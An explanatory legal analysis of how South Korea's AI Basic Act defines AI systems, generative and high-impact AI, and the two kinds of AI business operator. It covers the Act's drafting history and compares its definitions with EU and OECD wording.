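# Definitions of AI system and AI business operator in Korea's AI Basic Act

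## What is the AI Basic Act, and how did the committee settle its definitions?

The AI Basic Act is South Korea's general law on artificial intelligence (AI). Its full title calls it a framework act for developing AI and creating a foundation for trust, which is why some English texts call it the AI Framework Act. The National Assembly passed it on 26 December 2024, the government promulgated it on 21 January 2025, and it has been in force since 22 January 2026. The Ministry of Science and ICT (the science ministry) administers the Act and writes both non-binding guidelines and the Enforcement Decree, a binding presidential decree that supplies the details.

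The AI Basic Act combines functions that other countries split between several laws. It sets up institutions for national AI strategy, including a presidential council and a safety institute; it promotes the industry by supporting research, training data, data centres and small firms; and it regulates AI. *통합적 접근의 명암* (김 and 오마르, 2025), a paper for the American think tank ITIF, calls it the first law in the world to combine all three. Regulation is the smaller part of the Act, and the penalties are light. A breach can bring a corrective or suspension order from the ministry, or an administrative fine of up to 30 million won (about 20,000 US dollars), according to *Emulating Brussels but Recalibrating in Seoul* (Park, 2026), a law-review article that gives the fullest English account of how the Act came about.

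The ministry has announced a grace period for those fines of at least one year from the day the Act took effect, so none is due before 22 January 2027. The Ministry of Science and ICT's *인공지능 시대의 새로운 서막* (2024), the press release on the plenary vote, uses "one-year grace period" differently, to mean the wait between promulgation and entry into force.

### Eleven terms, two chains

Article 2 defines eleven terms. Two of them, "AI society" and "AI ethics", impose no duties on firms. Most of the rest form two chains, one about technology and one about business.

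The technology chain begins with "artificial intelligence" itself. In the English translation by a Georgetown University research centre, CSET's *Framework Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence and Establishment of Trust* (2025), this means human intellectual abilities put into electronic form, among them learning, reasoning, perception, judgment and a grasp of language. Next comes the "AI system", an AI-based system that infers outputs such as predictions or decisions. The chain then forks. "Generative AI" is an AI system that produces text, sound, images and similar output. "High-impact AI" is an AI system that may significantly affect human life, safety or fundamental rights and that somebody uses in a listed field. The fields are:

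- energy supply and drinking water
- health care and medical devices
- nuclear materials and facilities
- biometric analysis in criminal investigations
- decisions that weigh heavily on a person's rights, such as hiring and lending
- transport
- decisions by public bodies that affect the public
- the assessment of pupils up to secondary school
- anything further that the Enforcement Decree adds

A program is high-impact AI only if it is both dangerous and used in one of the listed fields, so being used in a hospital is not enough by itself. The program must also meet the definitions of "AI" and "AI system", because each term builds on the one before it.

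The business chain of definitions starts with "AI industry", the industry that makes or distributes products using AI or AI technology, or provides related services. "AI technology" means the hardware, software and application techniques needed to implement AI, and its use in this definition links the technology chain to the business chain. The next business term is "AI business operator", which covers two kinds of operator. A development operator develops and provides AI, while a utilization operator uses AI supplied by a development operator to provide products or services. A "user" receives an AI product or service. An "affected person" is someone whose life, safety or fundamental rights the product or service significantly affects, whether or not that person receives it.

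A firm has duties under Articles 31 to 36 only if it is an AI business operator. In most cases, it must also deal in a type of AI that those articles cover.

| Article | What the operator must do | What triggers the duty |
|---|---|---|
| 31 | Tell users beforehand that a product or service runs on AI; label AI-generated output | High-impact or generative AI for the notice; generative AI for the labels |
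| 32 | Manage safety risks | An AI system whose training took at least 10^26 operations, the threshold in the Enforcement Decree |
| 33 | Check in advance whether the AI is high-impact, and ask the ministry to confirm if necessary | Any AI, or any product or service using it |
| 34 | Run plans for risk management, explanation of results and user protection, among other measures | High-impact AI |
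| 35 | Try to assess the effect on people's fundamental rights | A product or service using high-impact AI |
| 36 | Appoint a representative in Korea | An operator based abroad that exceeds set thresholds |

Article 33 is where the breadth of the root definition directly burdens operators. An operator cannot know that its software falls outside "high-impact AI" without checking, so everyone who provides "AI" has a duty to check, including providers of payroll software if it counts as AI. Article 32 instead applies according to the amount of computation, regardless of the field of use or the kind of output.

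The table has no column for the type of operator because the statute hardly uses the distinction. Park points out that the statute assigns duties to a single category, the AI business operator, and that the ministry later had to work out which duties apply to each kind of operator. Most of the protection goes to "users", and Park reads the impact assessment in Article 35 as the only regulatory duty that protects affected persons.

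The text described above dates from 2025. The Assembly has since amended the Act, most recently by Act No. 21311 of 20 January 2026, two days before the Act took effect. The article headings published by the Korea Legislation Research Institute (2026) show changes to strategy and promotion. They include new articles on help with the cost of using AI products (Article 17-2) and on research institutes (Articles 22-2 and 22-3). The strategy body, called the "National Artificial Intelligence Committee" in the original headings (Korea Legislation Research Institute, 2025), has been renamed and is now a presidential council. The list of terms in Article 2 seems unchanged, because Park cites the amended Act and still places high-impact AI and generative AI at items 4 and 5 and the business operator at item 7. However, the wording within an item could have changed without affecting the numbering.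 A later bill, under deliberation since 27 July 2026 according to Digital Policy Alert's *Bill amending AI Basic Act* (2026), concerns disclosure rules for generative AI.

### The bill of 2021 and the overlap nobody fixed

The science ministry had wanted a law since the government's National AI Strategy of December 2019, and it gave the drafting to one of its agencies. On 1 July 2021, Jung Pil-mo and other lawmakers introduced a bill in the Assembly. The bill defined an AI business operator as anyone engaged in economic activities related to the AI industry, and a user as anyone who used a product or service based on AI technology.

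The Business Software Alliance (BSA), a trade group whose members included Microsoft, IBM and Amazon Web Services, noticed within a month that the definitions of "operator" and "user" overlapped. A company that merely uses AI in its business is also engaged in economic activity related to the AI industry, so every such user could count as an operator. An operator that builds on another company's AI is also using AI, so it could count as a user. It would then be unclear which firm had to comply. BSA's *Act on Creating Foundation for Trust and Fostering Artificial Intelligence* (2021) proposed limiting "operator" to organisations that develop, make or distribute AI, and "user" to the final user. It described users as the organisations that "ultimately deploy" AI, so a hospital or bank running a bought-in system would have counted as a user, free of the operator's duties. The supplier alone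 would have kept those duties, so the proposal suited suppliers less well than it may seem.

BSA also objected to the bill's category of AI "used in special areas", the forerunner of high-impact AI. If the sector alone decided what the category covered, it argued, a hospital's payroll system would be regulated as medical AI. BSA therefore asked that the category include only AI that both falls in a listed area and may endanger people or their dignity.

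By early 2023 lawmakers had proposed eleven bills. The Science, ICT, Broadcasting and Communications Committee (the Science and ICT Committee), which is responsible for the science ministry, was merging them. BSA understood that a bill by Yoon Doo-hyun would be the base. That bill already defined AI as the electronic implementation of human abilities, in almost the same words as the Act does today. It also set two conditions for AI in "high-risk areas". The AI had to be used in a listed field and be likely to have a significant impact on life, physical safety or fundamental rights. But the bill still defined an operator as anyone engaged in economic activity related to the AI industry.

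BSA (2023) asked for two larger changes. First, it wanted the OECD's definition of AI, which describes a machine-based system by its outputs (predictions, recommendations, decisions) and makes no comparison with human abilities. It argued that shared wording would make compliance across borders easier. Second, it wanted separate terms for developers and deployers of AI, with a firm that deploys its own system counting as both. In 2021 BSA had treated the deploying organisation as a user, but now it wanted to ensure that users were not counted as deployers.

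The letter is dated 13 February 2023. A subcommittee of the Science and ICT Committee approved the merged bill the next day, which left little time to draft new definitions.

That bill lapsed when the Assembly's term ended in 2024, but not because of its definitions. The science ministry had insisted on a clause declaring that new AI would be allowed first and regulated later. Civic groups attacked the clause in March 2023, and that August the National Human Rights Commission recommended deleting it. According to Park, who cites the committee's August 2024 review report, the principle was removed in the new Assembly.

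### Nineteen bills into one

The next Assembly started over with nineteen bills. *AI 기본법 제정안 국회 본회의 통과* (Shin & Kim, 2024) counts five from the ruling party, twelve from the opposition and two from both sides together, so the definitions did not obviously belong to one party. *인공지능 법안에 대한 시민사회 의견서* (2024), a civil-society opinion dated 31 October 2024, compares eleven of the nineteen bills and is the best guide to their wording. It comes from the digital committee of the lawyers' group Minbyun, the Institute for Digital Rights, the Korean Progressive Network Jinbonet and People's Solidarity for Participatory Democracy. Reading their comparison alongside the Act shows fairly well which wording was adopted.

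| Point | Most of the eleven bills | Alternatives on offer | The Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | Human intellectual abilities, electronically implemented | The OECD definition, which BSA and the civic groups wanted | The majority wording for "AI", with an OECD-style "AI system" beside it |
| Operator | Anyone in economic activity related to the AI industry | Development and utilization operators (three bills); provider and deployer (one bill) | Business related to the AI industry, in two kinds: development and utilization |
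| User | Whoever receives an AI product or service | Final user only (BSA in 2021) | The majority wording, plus a separate "affected person" |
| Risky AI | AI in high-risk areas | "High-risk AI" (two bills) | "High-impact AI" |

The merged text kept the old definition for "AI" and used the international one for "AI system". The international definition most likely came from the OECD's 2023 revision, which the civic groups quoted, because both that revision and the Act mention varying levels of autonomy and adaptiveness. The earlier OECD definition, which BSA quoted in early 2023, mentions varying levels of autonomy but not adaptiveness.

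The definition of AI business operator was a similar compromise. It kept the broad phrase about the AI industry from 2021 and took the split between development and utilization from the bills of Ahn Cheol-soo, Kwon Chil-seung and Hwang Hee. The committee did not adopt the distinction in Kim Woo-young's bill between those who develop and provide an AI product and those who operate an AI system for their own work or services. The civic groups considered that distinction the only clear one among the eleven bills.

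It is harder to tell from the drafts why each piece was adopted. Park argues that the ministry wanted a law quickly and put agreement between quarrelling parties ahead of a complete and coherent text, and that the committee was occupied with other matters. It also oversees broadcasting, one of the most bitterly disputed subjects in Korean politics, and eleven of its twenty members were former journalists, while three had a background in science or technology. This explanation fits the text, which keeps the old definition and adds the new one instead of choosing between them. But Park advised the ministry against the European model in 2021 and later chaired a group that drafted amendments to the Act, so this judgement of motives comes from one side of the argument.

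Park reports that "high-risk AI" became "high-impact AI" during the same merger, and names Canada's Artificial Intelligence and Data Act, a bill that died in January 2025, as an influence on the term. Yoon's bill had used the label "high-risk areas" but already made a "significant impact" part of the test, so the merger brought the label into line with the test. The merged text did not include BSA's stricter proposal, a "direct, substantial risk of harm". Compared with Jeong Jeom-sik's 2024 bill, which the civic groups used as their standard example, the list of fields has one addition, the assessment of pupils.

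### What the civic groups objected to

The four groups objected that the definition of "AI" was too broad. They argued that programs imitated parts of human intelligence long before the current technology. For example, conventional software translated texts before neural networks did it better, and a definition based on human abilities covers both. The groups also wanted wording compatible with other countries' laws.

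The terms for people and firms worried the four groups more. They asked whether a hospital that diagnoses patients with a company's AI tool is an operator or a user that receives an AI product, and what the patient is if the hospital is the user. They raised the same question about a welfare office that lets AI decide who gets benefits, and about a suspect whom the police profile with AI. The suspect receives no service and may never learn of the profiling. The groups argued that blurred roles leave it unclear who owes the duties and who holds the rights. They did not object to regulating firms that deploy AI, but they wanted the law to name this category of firm.

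Third, they thought the term "generative AI" was too narrow, because the models behind chatbots can also make predictions and support decisions. They asked for the broader term "general-purpose AI" and for safety duties on its more powerful forms. They also wanted bans on certain uses of AI, which only Kwon's bill contained, and penalties for operators who neglect their duties.

On 22 November, four days before the merger, the same groups issued another statement, whose title Park translates as "For Whom Is the AIFA?" (AIFA is Park's abbreviation for the Act). Park places it in a series of statements from 2023 to 2026 in which the groups consistently called for a European-style law with outright bans.

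The merged bill adopted some of what they wanted. It included an OECD-style definition, a split between kinds of operator and a safety duty that depends on training computation rather than on whether a model generates text. The clearest gain is the definition of "affected person", which covers the welfare applicant and the suspect. But the wording of "user" did not change, so the hospital question stayed open. The new term also has very little effect. Writing for APC, an international association of civic networks, Jinbonet president Byoung-il Oh welcomed the definition but said that the Act gives affected persons neither rights nor remedies. Oh also objected to the missing bans, the narrow scope of high-impact AI, weak penalties, the lack of duties for general-purpose AI and a new exemption for defence and national security. By Oh's count, the bill had gone through only two meetings of the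 review subcommittee.

### Pass first, amend later

The Science and ICT Committee merged the nineteen bills on 26 November 2024 into a single text, No. 2206772. A bill then goes to the Legislation and Judiciary Committee before the full Assembly votes. On 17 December, that committee argued about which AI the law should exempt, not about Article 2. According to Asia Business Daily's *AI Basic Act Passes Judiciary Committee*, the opposition lawmaker Kim Yong-min objected that a presidential decree would decide which defence and security AI was exempt, and suggested treating defence AI as high-impact AI instead. The science minister, Yoo Sang-im, answered that this was a basic law and that later legislation could deal with whatever needed its own rules.

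The committee's chair took the same view of the whole bill. According to the minutes Park quotes, the chair said the Assembly should pass the law first and fix any unfinished parts by amendment, and that for the time being it was right for the law to be "taken forward with the passenger doors open". This approach creates a problem for definitions that it would not create for, say, a subsidy programme, because firms have to know whether they are operators from the first day the duties apply. Until an amendment comes, they can find out only from the ministry's decree and guidelines.

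The full Assembly voted nine days later, on 26 December. It had impeached President Yoon Suk Yeol on 14 December for declaring martial law. The parties agreed on very little that month, but APC records no partisan disagreement over this bill.

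## What counts as an AI system or as generative AI, and is the definition too broad?

A firm that wants to know whether the Act applies to its software has to start with the definition of "artificial intelligence", because the other technology terms all build on it. In CSET's translation, AI is "the electronic implementation of human intellectual abilities", with five examples that run from learning to understanding language. This covers programs written line by line as well as those that learned their behaviour from data. The list of abilities is open, and the Act does not specify how many a program needs. Very little software would count if it needed all five, so one must be enough. But then a spelling checker is AI, and arguably so is a pocket calculator, since arithmetic is a human intellectual ability.

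Loose definitions of AI are common. In *Defining Artificial Intelligence*, Weitzel (2025) analysed one hundred definitions from sixty-two jurisdictions and international bodies. A quarter of the jurisdictions used wording broad enough to count a sundial as AI. Korea's definition excludes sundials because it contains the word "electronic", but that word excludes little else.

"AI technology" is broader still. It covers any hardware or software that AI needs, so graphics chips and databases both qualify. This breadth does little direct harm because the term is used mostly in the articles on government support for research.

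DLA Piper's *Artificial Intelligence in South Korea* reports that the January 2026 amendment added a definition of "training data". DLA Piper's summary of the amended law still describes "AI" and "AI system" in the original terms.

### "AI system" beside the EU's definition

Korea's Act defines an "AI system" as an "AI-based system" that meets several further conditions. Those conditions resemble the OECD's, but a program must also meet a test based on human intellectual abilities to count as "AI-based". Article 3(1) of the EU AI Act, the European Union's 2024 regulation, uses "machine-based" instead, which covers every computer program.

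The table compares the rest, with the Korean wording from CSET and the EU wording from the European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025).

| Element | Korea, Article 2 | EU, Article 3(1) |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | "various levels" | "varying levels" |
| Adaptation | "various levels" of adaptability | "may exhibit adaptiveness after deployment" |
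| Objectives | "a given objective" | "explicit or implicit objectives" |
| Inference | infers results | "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs" |
| Named outputs | predictions, recommendations, decisions | predictions, content, recommendations, decisions |
| Effect | on real and virtual environments | on physical or virtual environments |

The Korean wording is probably modelled on the OECD's 2023 revision, but it leaves out implicit objectives and content as an output. Its "given objective" and shorter list of outputs match the OECD's earlier definition, so the Korean text appears to combine the two. The US definition reproduced in *Artificial Intelligence*, a page from the American defence research institute INSS, keeps the same phrasing, "a given set of human-defined objectives".

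The Ministry of Science and ICT interprets a "given" objective to include implicit objectives formed by training data, according to its guideline on the duties of high-impact operators. A system whose goals emerged in training can therefore meet the definition. The definition also covers systems that generate content, although its list of outputs doesn't mention content. The Act defines generative AI as a kind of AI system, so content has to fall under "such as" in that list. Otherwise, no system could qualify as generative AI.

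Adaptability is more awkward because the Korean text lacks the word "may", which the European Commission takes to mean that an AI system need not be able to learn after release. Read strictly, the Korean text could exclude a chatbot whose model is fixed before release and does not learn from conversations. The ministry avoids this by counting changes in behaviour "before or after" deployment, so ordinary training is enough.

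The EU and Korean definitions differ most in what a system must infer. Under the EU definition, it must infer *how* to generate its outputs, and the Commission connects this with the building phase, when the system derives its method from data or from knowledge that experts have encoded. This requirement does the most to narrow the EU definition, and the Korean definition has no equivalent. It only requires a system to infer the result, which almost any program that calculates a forecast could be said to do.

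### Where the Commission and the ministry draw the line

The European Commission approved a draft of its guidelines on 6 February 2025 and issued the final version on 29 July. They are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative interpretation. The Commission places four kinds of software outside the definition:

- aids to mathematical optimisation, including linear and logistic regression, and machine learning that merely speeds up a physics simulation or allocates satellite bandwidth
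- basic data processing, such as database queries, ordinary spreadsheets and sales dashboards
- classical heuristics, such as a chess program that searches moves and scores positions by fixed rules
- simple prediction, such as taking last week's average temperature as tomorrow's forecast

The Commission's examples are more useful than its reasoning. It accepts that some of this software infers "in a narrow manner" but considers its ability to analyse patterns and adjust its output too limited to count as AI. It also suggests that many years of established use is one sign that a system only does basic data processing, but a program's age is a poor guide to what it does or whom it affects.

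Data Protection Report's *The Commission's guidelines on AI systems* (2025), a legal commentary on the draft, found no obvious logic connecting the examples. The final guidelines have the same problem. They list "search and optimisation methods" among AI techniques but exclude the chess program, which works by search. They treat early expert systems for medical diagnosis as AI and later mention "non-AI medical device expert systems" without explaining the difference.

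The exclusion of regression is also disputed. *AI system definition guidelines fail to provide clarity*, a critique by the Irish civil-liberties group ICCL, argues that the EU Act still covers logistic regression when an authority uses it to decide who is eligible for public assistance.

The Korean ministry issued five guidelines after the Act took effect. Shin & Kim list them as covering transparency, safety, the assessment of high-impact AI, the responsibilities of high-impact AI operators, and impact assessment. The glossary in the guideline on operators' responsibilities distinguishes AI systems from other software by explaining terms, and has no list of excluded software. It defines autonomy as a system's ability to learn from data, judge its surroundings and operate without direct human intervention, and describes adaptability as a characteristic of systems based on machine learning.

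Applied literally, this excludes more than the Commission's list does, because only systems that use machine learning would count as AI systems. The ministry may not have meant to go that far, since the guideline is not binding and the statutory definition does not mention machine learning. Still, the guideline treats AI separately from ordinary software because AI's results can be unpredictable, given that algorithms are not always deterministic, causes are unclear and systems learn by themselves. Rule-following programs mostly lack those traits.

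### What makes an AI system "generative"

An AI system is generative if it produces text, images or other output by "mimicking the structure and characteristics of the input data", according to the translation of the Act published by the legal directory Chambers. A language model fits this description fairly well. During training, it repeatedly predicts the next piece of a text and adjusts its internal numbers after comparing its guess with the real one, so the text it later writes has the patterns of its training text. A spam filter also learns from text, but it classifies emails rather than writing them.

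"Input data" is the weak point in the definition's wording, because the definition makes sense only if the term includes training data. In everyday use, the input to a chatbot is the question a user types, and a good answer does not mimic the question. The ministry uses a similarly broad meaning when it explains adaptability, treating data as input whether a developer or a user enters them.

Developers also train some systems through reinforcement learning, in which a system tries things and receives rewards for good results. A chatbot trained with both text and rewards still imitates, so it stays inside the definition. A system that learned to compose music entirely from rewards might fall outside it, because it had no existing music to imitate.

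President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 used very similar wording, defining generative AI as models that "emulate the structure and characteristics of input data" to generate synthetic content. That definition applied to AI models rather than AI systems, the Act's term, and the similarity does not prove that the Korean committee copied the order. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, the day before Korea promulgated the Act.

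The EU Act does not define "generative AI" but covers the same software in two ways. Article 50 requires providers of systems that generate synthetic sound, images, video or text to mark the output as artificial. This duty depends only on the output, regardless of whether the system imitates its data. Chapter V separately regulates general-purpose AI models, which can perform a wide range of tasks and which other firms can build into their own products.

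Article 2 of Korea's AI Basic Act does not define a term for an AI model. The only Korean rule close to Chapter V of the EU AI Act is the safety duty in Article 32, which applies to an "AI system" based on the amount of computation used to train it. The missing term matters to suppliers. In comments on the draft Enforcement Decree, BSA asked the ministry to apply the high-impact duties to AI systems rather than the underlying models, because the same model can have both harmless and dangerous uses.

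### A spreadsheet, an expert system and a chatbot

Suppose a shopkeeper enters past prices and sales into a spreadsheet, which fits the line *sales = a + b × price* by choosing the *a* and *b* that minimize the squared errors. The shopkeeper then uses the line to forecast sales at next month's price. Under the Korean text, this is AI if "learning" includes estimating two numbers, since the output is plainly a prediction. It probably isn't an AI system under the ministry's glossary, because the shopkeeper does everything except the arithmetic. It is unclear whether it meets the definition in Article 3(1) of the EU Act, although the software did derive its formula from data. The Commission's guidelines exclude it both as a regression and as an ordinary spreadsheet.

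In a medical expert system, doctors write several hundred rules of the form "if the patient has this symptom and that test result, suspect this disease", and the program applies them to each new patient. The program fits the Korean definition of AI very well, because it is an electronic version of a doctor's reasoning. But it never changes its own behaviour, so it is an AI system only if the "various levels" of adaptability in the definition of that term can include none. If the ministry's explanation is right, they cannot, and the program is AI but not an AI system. It therefore cannot be high-impact AI, even if its advice is dangerous.

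In the EU, the same program is an AI system according to the Commission's guidelines, which give medical expert systems as an example of inference from encoded knowledge. Yet Recital 12 of the EU Act excludes systems that only execute rules "defined solely by natural persons". Data Protection Report points out this contradiction in the recital and argues that the guidelines made it worse.

The chatbot is easier to classify. It handles language, learned its behaviour from data and produces text, so under Korea's Act it is AI, an AI system and generative AI. Under the EU AI Act, it is an AI system subject to Article 50, and it usually runs on a general-purpose AI model.

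### ITIF's replacement

The complaint that "AI system" is too broad comes in a developed form from ITIF's *One Law Sets South Korea's AI Policy*, the English edition of Kim and Omaar's paper of September 2025. They accept a wide notion of AI for strategy and industrial support but want the regulatory articles to cover only systems that create new problems of governance. By that standard, they argue, the definition is:

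- too broad, because ordinary software also makes predictions and recommendations
- vague, because "AI-based", "autonomy" and "adaptability" have no clear technical meaning
- unstable, because a definition tied to such general functions takes in both old statistical tools and future inventions, and the Assembly will have to keep amending it

The spreadsheet shows that the first criticism is a fair reading of the statute. The ministry's glossary partly answers the second, but it does not explain "AI-based", the most troublesome of the three terms. The third is harder to judge, because the OECD had to revise its own definition within five years, while Korea's open list of outputs covered generative AI without difficulty.

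ITIF proposes to define an AI system as one that uses machine learning to infer how to achieve given objectives, "based on parameters unknown to the provider or user". Its outputs would be content, predictions, recommendations and decisions that influence its environment. Parameters are numbers set during training, such as *a* and *b* in the shopkeeper's line or the billions of weights in a chatbot. The advantages of this text are that it drops "AI-based", and with it the comparison with human abilities, and that it restores the "how" that the Korean wording lacks.

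The expert system would fall outside the definition because it does not use machine learning. Excluding it is defensible, since anyone who has its rules can inspect them, but the exclusion would apply even to a program that recommends drug doses.

The clause about unknown parameters works less well. It excludes the spreadsheet because the shopkeeper can see *a* and *b* on the sheet. But if the shopkeeper puts the same formula behind a web page, the parameters are unknown to visitors, and the formula becomes an AI system if fitting a line counts as machine learning. ITIF gives statistical models in spreadsheets as an example of what the law should not cover, yet under its own text, coverage can depend on whether the user can see the coefficients.

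Open-weight models cause the opposite problem. The definition covers a closed chatbot because its users do not have the parameters, even though the company behind it has all of them. The developer of an open-weight model publishes the parameters for anyone to download, so the provider and any user who downloads the model both have them. Taken literally, the definition excludes the open-weight model, although it may be just as capable.

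ITIF presumably means that nobody *understands* the parameters. The ministry's guideline supports this view of the technology. In it, the ministry warns firms building on open-source models that they can hardly know the internal logic completely, and advises them to focus on testing inputs and outputs. But understanding comes in degrees, and if the definition depended on it, the law's scope would shift as research progressed. Deleting the clause and keeping "machine learning" would be simpler, though the law would again cover some regressions.

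The proposal also leaves the definition of "artificial intelligence" unchanged, so it would speed up the advance check under Article 33 but not remove it. ITIF wants to replace that article separately.

### How much the breadth costs

Most software that meets the definition faces few or no further requirements. The Commission likewise expects the "vast majority" of AI systems to face no requirements under the EU Act. In Korea, the main duties apply to generative AI, high-impact AI or very large training runs. For the duties on large training runs to apply, according to DLA Piper, the system must also use cutting-edge technology and pose a significant risk.

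The shopkeeper therefore has no obligations under the Act for the spreadsheet, and even a firm selling such a tool would only have to carry out the Article 33 check. DLA Piper's list of breaches that can lead to an investigation or a fine does not include failing to do that check.

This reply does not help much when an older statistical method is used in a listed field. Lenders have long used logistic regression to estimate whether an applicant will repay. Lending is on the list for high-impact AI, and the impact on the applicant is easily significant. The lender must then manage risks and explain results if a regression is an AI system, which the text leaves unclear. A broad reading gives lenders new duties for formulas they have used for decades, while a narrow one protects an applicant rejected by a neural network but not one rejected by a formula for the same reasons.

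Article 31(3) also relies on the definition of "AI system". An operator that uses an AI system to provide artificial sound, images or video that are hard to tell from reality must make clear that an AI system generated them. For artistic works, the operator may do this in a way that does not interfere with their display or enjoyment. The system does not have to be "generative", so an operator cannot avoid the rule by arguing that its system does not imitate its input data.

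But the operator can argue that the software is not an AI system. Film studios make lifelike scenes with software that calculates how light falls on objects artists have modelled by hand. If that software is not "AI-based", the studio does not have to label the scenes under this rule, however convincing they are. In practice, the ministry seems to have deepfakes in mind. According to Asia Business Daily's *When and How Should AI-Generated Content Be Labeled?*, the ministry's transparency guidelines treat deepfakes as generative content that needs a label people can clearly recognise.

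## Who is an AI business operator, and what separates the two kinds?

Software that counts as high-impact or generative AI creates duties only for an AI business operator. The table gives Article 2's definitions of that term and related ones. It follows the English text from NYCU, a university in Taiwan, but keeps the names "development operator" and "utilization operator".

| Term | Meaning in Article 2 |
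|---|---|
| AI industry | The industry that develops, makes or distributes products using AI or AI technology ("AI products"), or provides services related to them ("AI services") |
| AI business operator | A corporation, organisation, individual or public body that does business related to the AI industry and is one of the two kinds below |
| AI development operator | One that "develops and provides AI" |
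| AI utilization operator | One that provides AI products or AI services using AI from a development operator |
| User | One who receives AI products or AI services |
| Affected person | One whose life, physical safety or fundamental rights an AI product or service significantly affects |

An AI business operator must do business related to the AI industry and must be a development operator, a utilization operator or both. The first condition is broad. "AI technology" includes hardware, so a company that builds servers for training AI belongs to the AI industry, but it is not an operator unless it also provides AI. CCIA (2025), an American trade association for technology companies, told the ministry that the term "AI business operator" was too broad and that the Act and the draft decree applied it inconsistently. The complaint about breadth fits the first condition better than the whole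 definition.

An AI business operator can be any size. The Future of Privacy Forum's *South Korea's New AI Framework Act* lists individuals and government agencies alongside corporations, so a city that offers its residents a chatbot can be an operator. Foreign firms can be operators too, although only large ones need a representative in Korea. The thresholds include annual sales of 1 trillion won, AI sales of 10 billion won in Korea, and a million daily users there. Only Google and OpenAI met the criteria in January 2026, according to Asia Business Daily's *Users Utilizing AI-Generated Images and Videos Are Not Subject to Regulation*, a report on the ministry's 20 January press briefing.

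### A trap in translation

A utilization operator supplies AI products or services, and a user receives them. A company that sells a writing assistant built on another firm's model is a utilization operator, and the office worker who subscribes to it is a user.

English texts often blur utilization operators and users because both Korean terms contain *iyong*, "use". The Vietnamese law journal Pháp luật và Phát triển calls the utilization operator an "AI User" and the recipient a "User". *Publication of Draft Public Notices and Guidelines* (2025), a summary by the Korean law firm Bae, Kim & Lee, calls utilization operators "users" and their customers "end-users", so its statement that "users" must carry out explanation measures applies to the operators, not their customers. NYCU's version uses "AI deployer", which can also mislead because a "deployer" in EU law is a business that uses AI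 in its own work, and the Korean ministry treats such a business as a user.

### What each kind has to do

The ministry used the decree and guidelines to divide the Act's duties between the two kinds of operator. The table shows this division as Park reports it.

| Duty | Development operator | Utilization operator |
|---|---|---|
| Notice to users and labels on output (Article 31) | No | Yes |
| Safety of systems trained with very large amounts of computation (Article 32) | Yes | No |
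| Checking whether AI is high-impact (Article 33) | Yes | No |
| Measures for high-impact AI (Article 34) | Yes | Yes |
| Impact assessment (Article 35) | No | Yes |
| Representative in Korea, for large foreign firms (Article 36) | Yes | Yes |

Article 34 requires both kinds of operator to manage risks, keep records and arrange human supervision. Only development operators must document how the model works and which data trained it, and only utilization operators must set out how they will explain results to users.

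A utilization operator can often rely on its supplier's work, as Andrew Eichen explains in a guide for the privacy association IAPP. If the developer has taken the required measures for risk management, explanation or user protection, the utilization operator may adopt them and count as compliant, unless it has materially modified the system. It must still arrange human oversight and keep its own documents.

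### Modified, commissioned and in-house AI

In general, according to Eichen, modifying AI counts as developing it if the change significantly affects performance. For high-impact AI, the ministry considers how closely the system still resembles the original, whether its purpose has changed, and whether the original developer could have foreseen the change. For the very large systems under Article 32, several kinds of change can make a downstream firm responsible for safety:

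- retraining at least a third of the parameters (Eichen's text has "retaining", evidently a misprint)
- fine-tuning, or further training for a narrower purpose, that changes the system's scope or risks
- changing the system's architecture
- combining the system with high-impact AI
- deploying it in new settings that widen its use

A firm can do either of the last two without altering the model's parameters. Its legal position can therefore change because of where it puts a model, even if it has no engineers able to build one.

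Park, by contrast, writes that neither the Act nor the guidelines explain how roles shift after a substantial change. Eichen's examples are specific enough to show that this is wrong for the firm that makes the change. The original developer's position is less clear, because Eichen mentions no rule that releases it from its duties, and Park adds that the guidelines leave open whether general-purpose models fall under the high-impact rules. Eichen also attributes the tests to the decree and the guidelines without saying which come from each, although only the decree is binding.

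A firm that commissions AI from a contractor may count as the developer if it has sufficient control over the design. A bank that chooses the training data and sets the performance targets has a much stronger claim to that status than one that orders a finished product. Eichen does not specify how much control is sufficient. Even if the bank counts as a developer, the contractor may count as one too, because it has also developed AI and provided it to someone.

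A firm holds both statuses if it develops a model and also uses it to provide a product or service. The definition of a utilization operator fits such a firm awkwardly, because it refers to using AI "provided by" a development operator, and here the firm has to be its own supplier. But the ministry's scheme depends on firms being able to hold both statuses. Shin & Kim, a Korean law firm, give Naver and OpenAI as typical development operators. If OpenAI were only a development operator, nobody would have to label ChatGPT's output for its direct users, because the labelling duty falls on utilization operators.

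Internal use is outside the definition because an operator has to provide AI to somebody. Eichen limits this exclusion to experiments, testing and reference, while Park, citing the ministry's guideline on identifying high-impact AI, describes a wider exclusion for firms that use AI internally to develop the products or services their own business needs.

According to Shin & Kim's *AI Basic Act Update* (2026), operators are exempt from all or part of the notice and labelling duties when they use AI solely for their internal business. For example, a company that sells a chatbot does not have to label the memos that its own staff draft with it. The exemption covers only Article 31, so it does not settle whether a firm has duties for high-impact AI that it uses in-house.

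### Four cases

At the January briefing, ministry officials said that someone who builds an image generator at home is an AI business operator if they keep using and updating it for promotion or profit, but not if they make images purely as a hobby or just once. Such an operator must ensure that the images users make with the generator carry a watermark.

This distinction fits the word "business" in the definition, but one case remains difficult. A shopkeeper might build a generator, let nobody else use it, and make advertisements with it every week. That use is continuous and commercial, but the shopkeeper provides no AI to anyone. Siseop Shim, the official who gave the presentation, also said an operator must provide AI products or services. The ministry's example therefore makes most sense if other people can use the generator.

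The law firm Shin & Kim gives the example of a lender that develops its own generative AI and uses it to provide a loan-screening service. The lender is both a development operator and a utilization operator, and it provides both generative and high-impact AI, so nearly every duty in the Act could apply to it. The example works best if the lender sells the service to other lenders, because it is harder to say that a lender "provides" AI when it screens only its own applicants. The high-impact duties also do not apply, in the ministry's view, if an employee reviews the AI's output and makes the final decision on the loan.

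A firm that puts another company's model into its own product is normally a utilization operator. Shin & Kim suggest Wrtn Technologies, a Korean company whose writing service runs on AI models, as a possible example. Such a firm's status changes if it modifies the model enough or builds a general-purpose model into a high-impact system. Eichen reports that, under the ministry's guidance, such integration makes the firm a development operator with both sets of duties. This could be hard on a small company because it would have to document the design and training data of a model whose maker may disclose neither. However, Article 34 requires explanations only as far as they are technically feasible.

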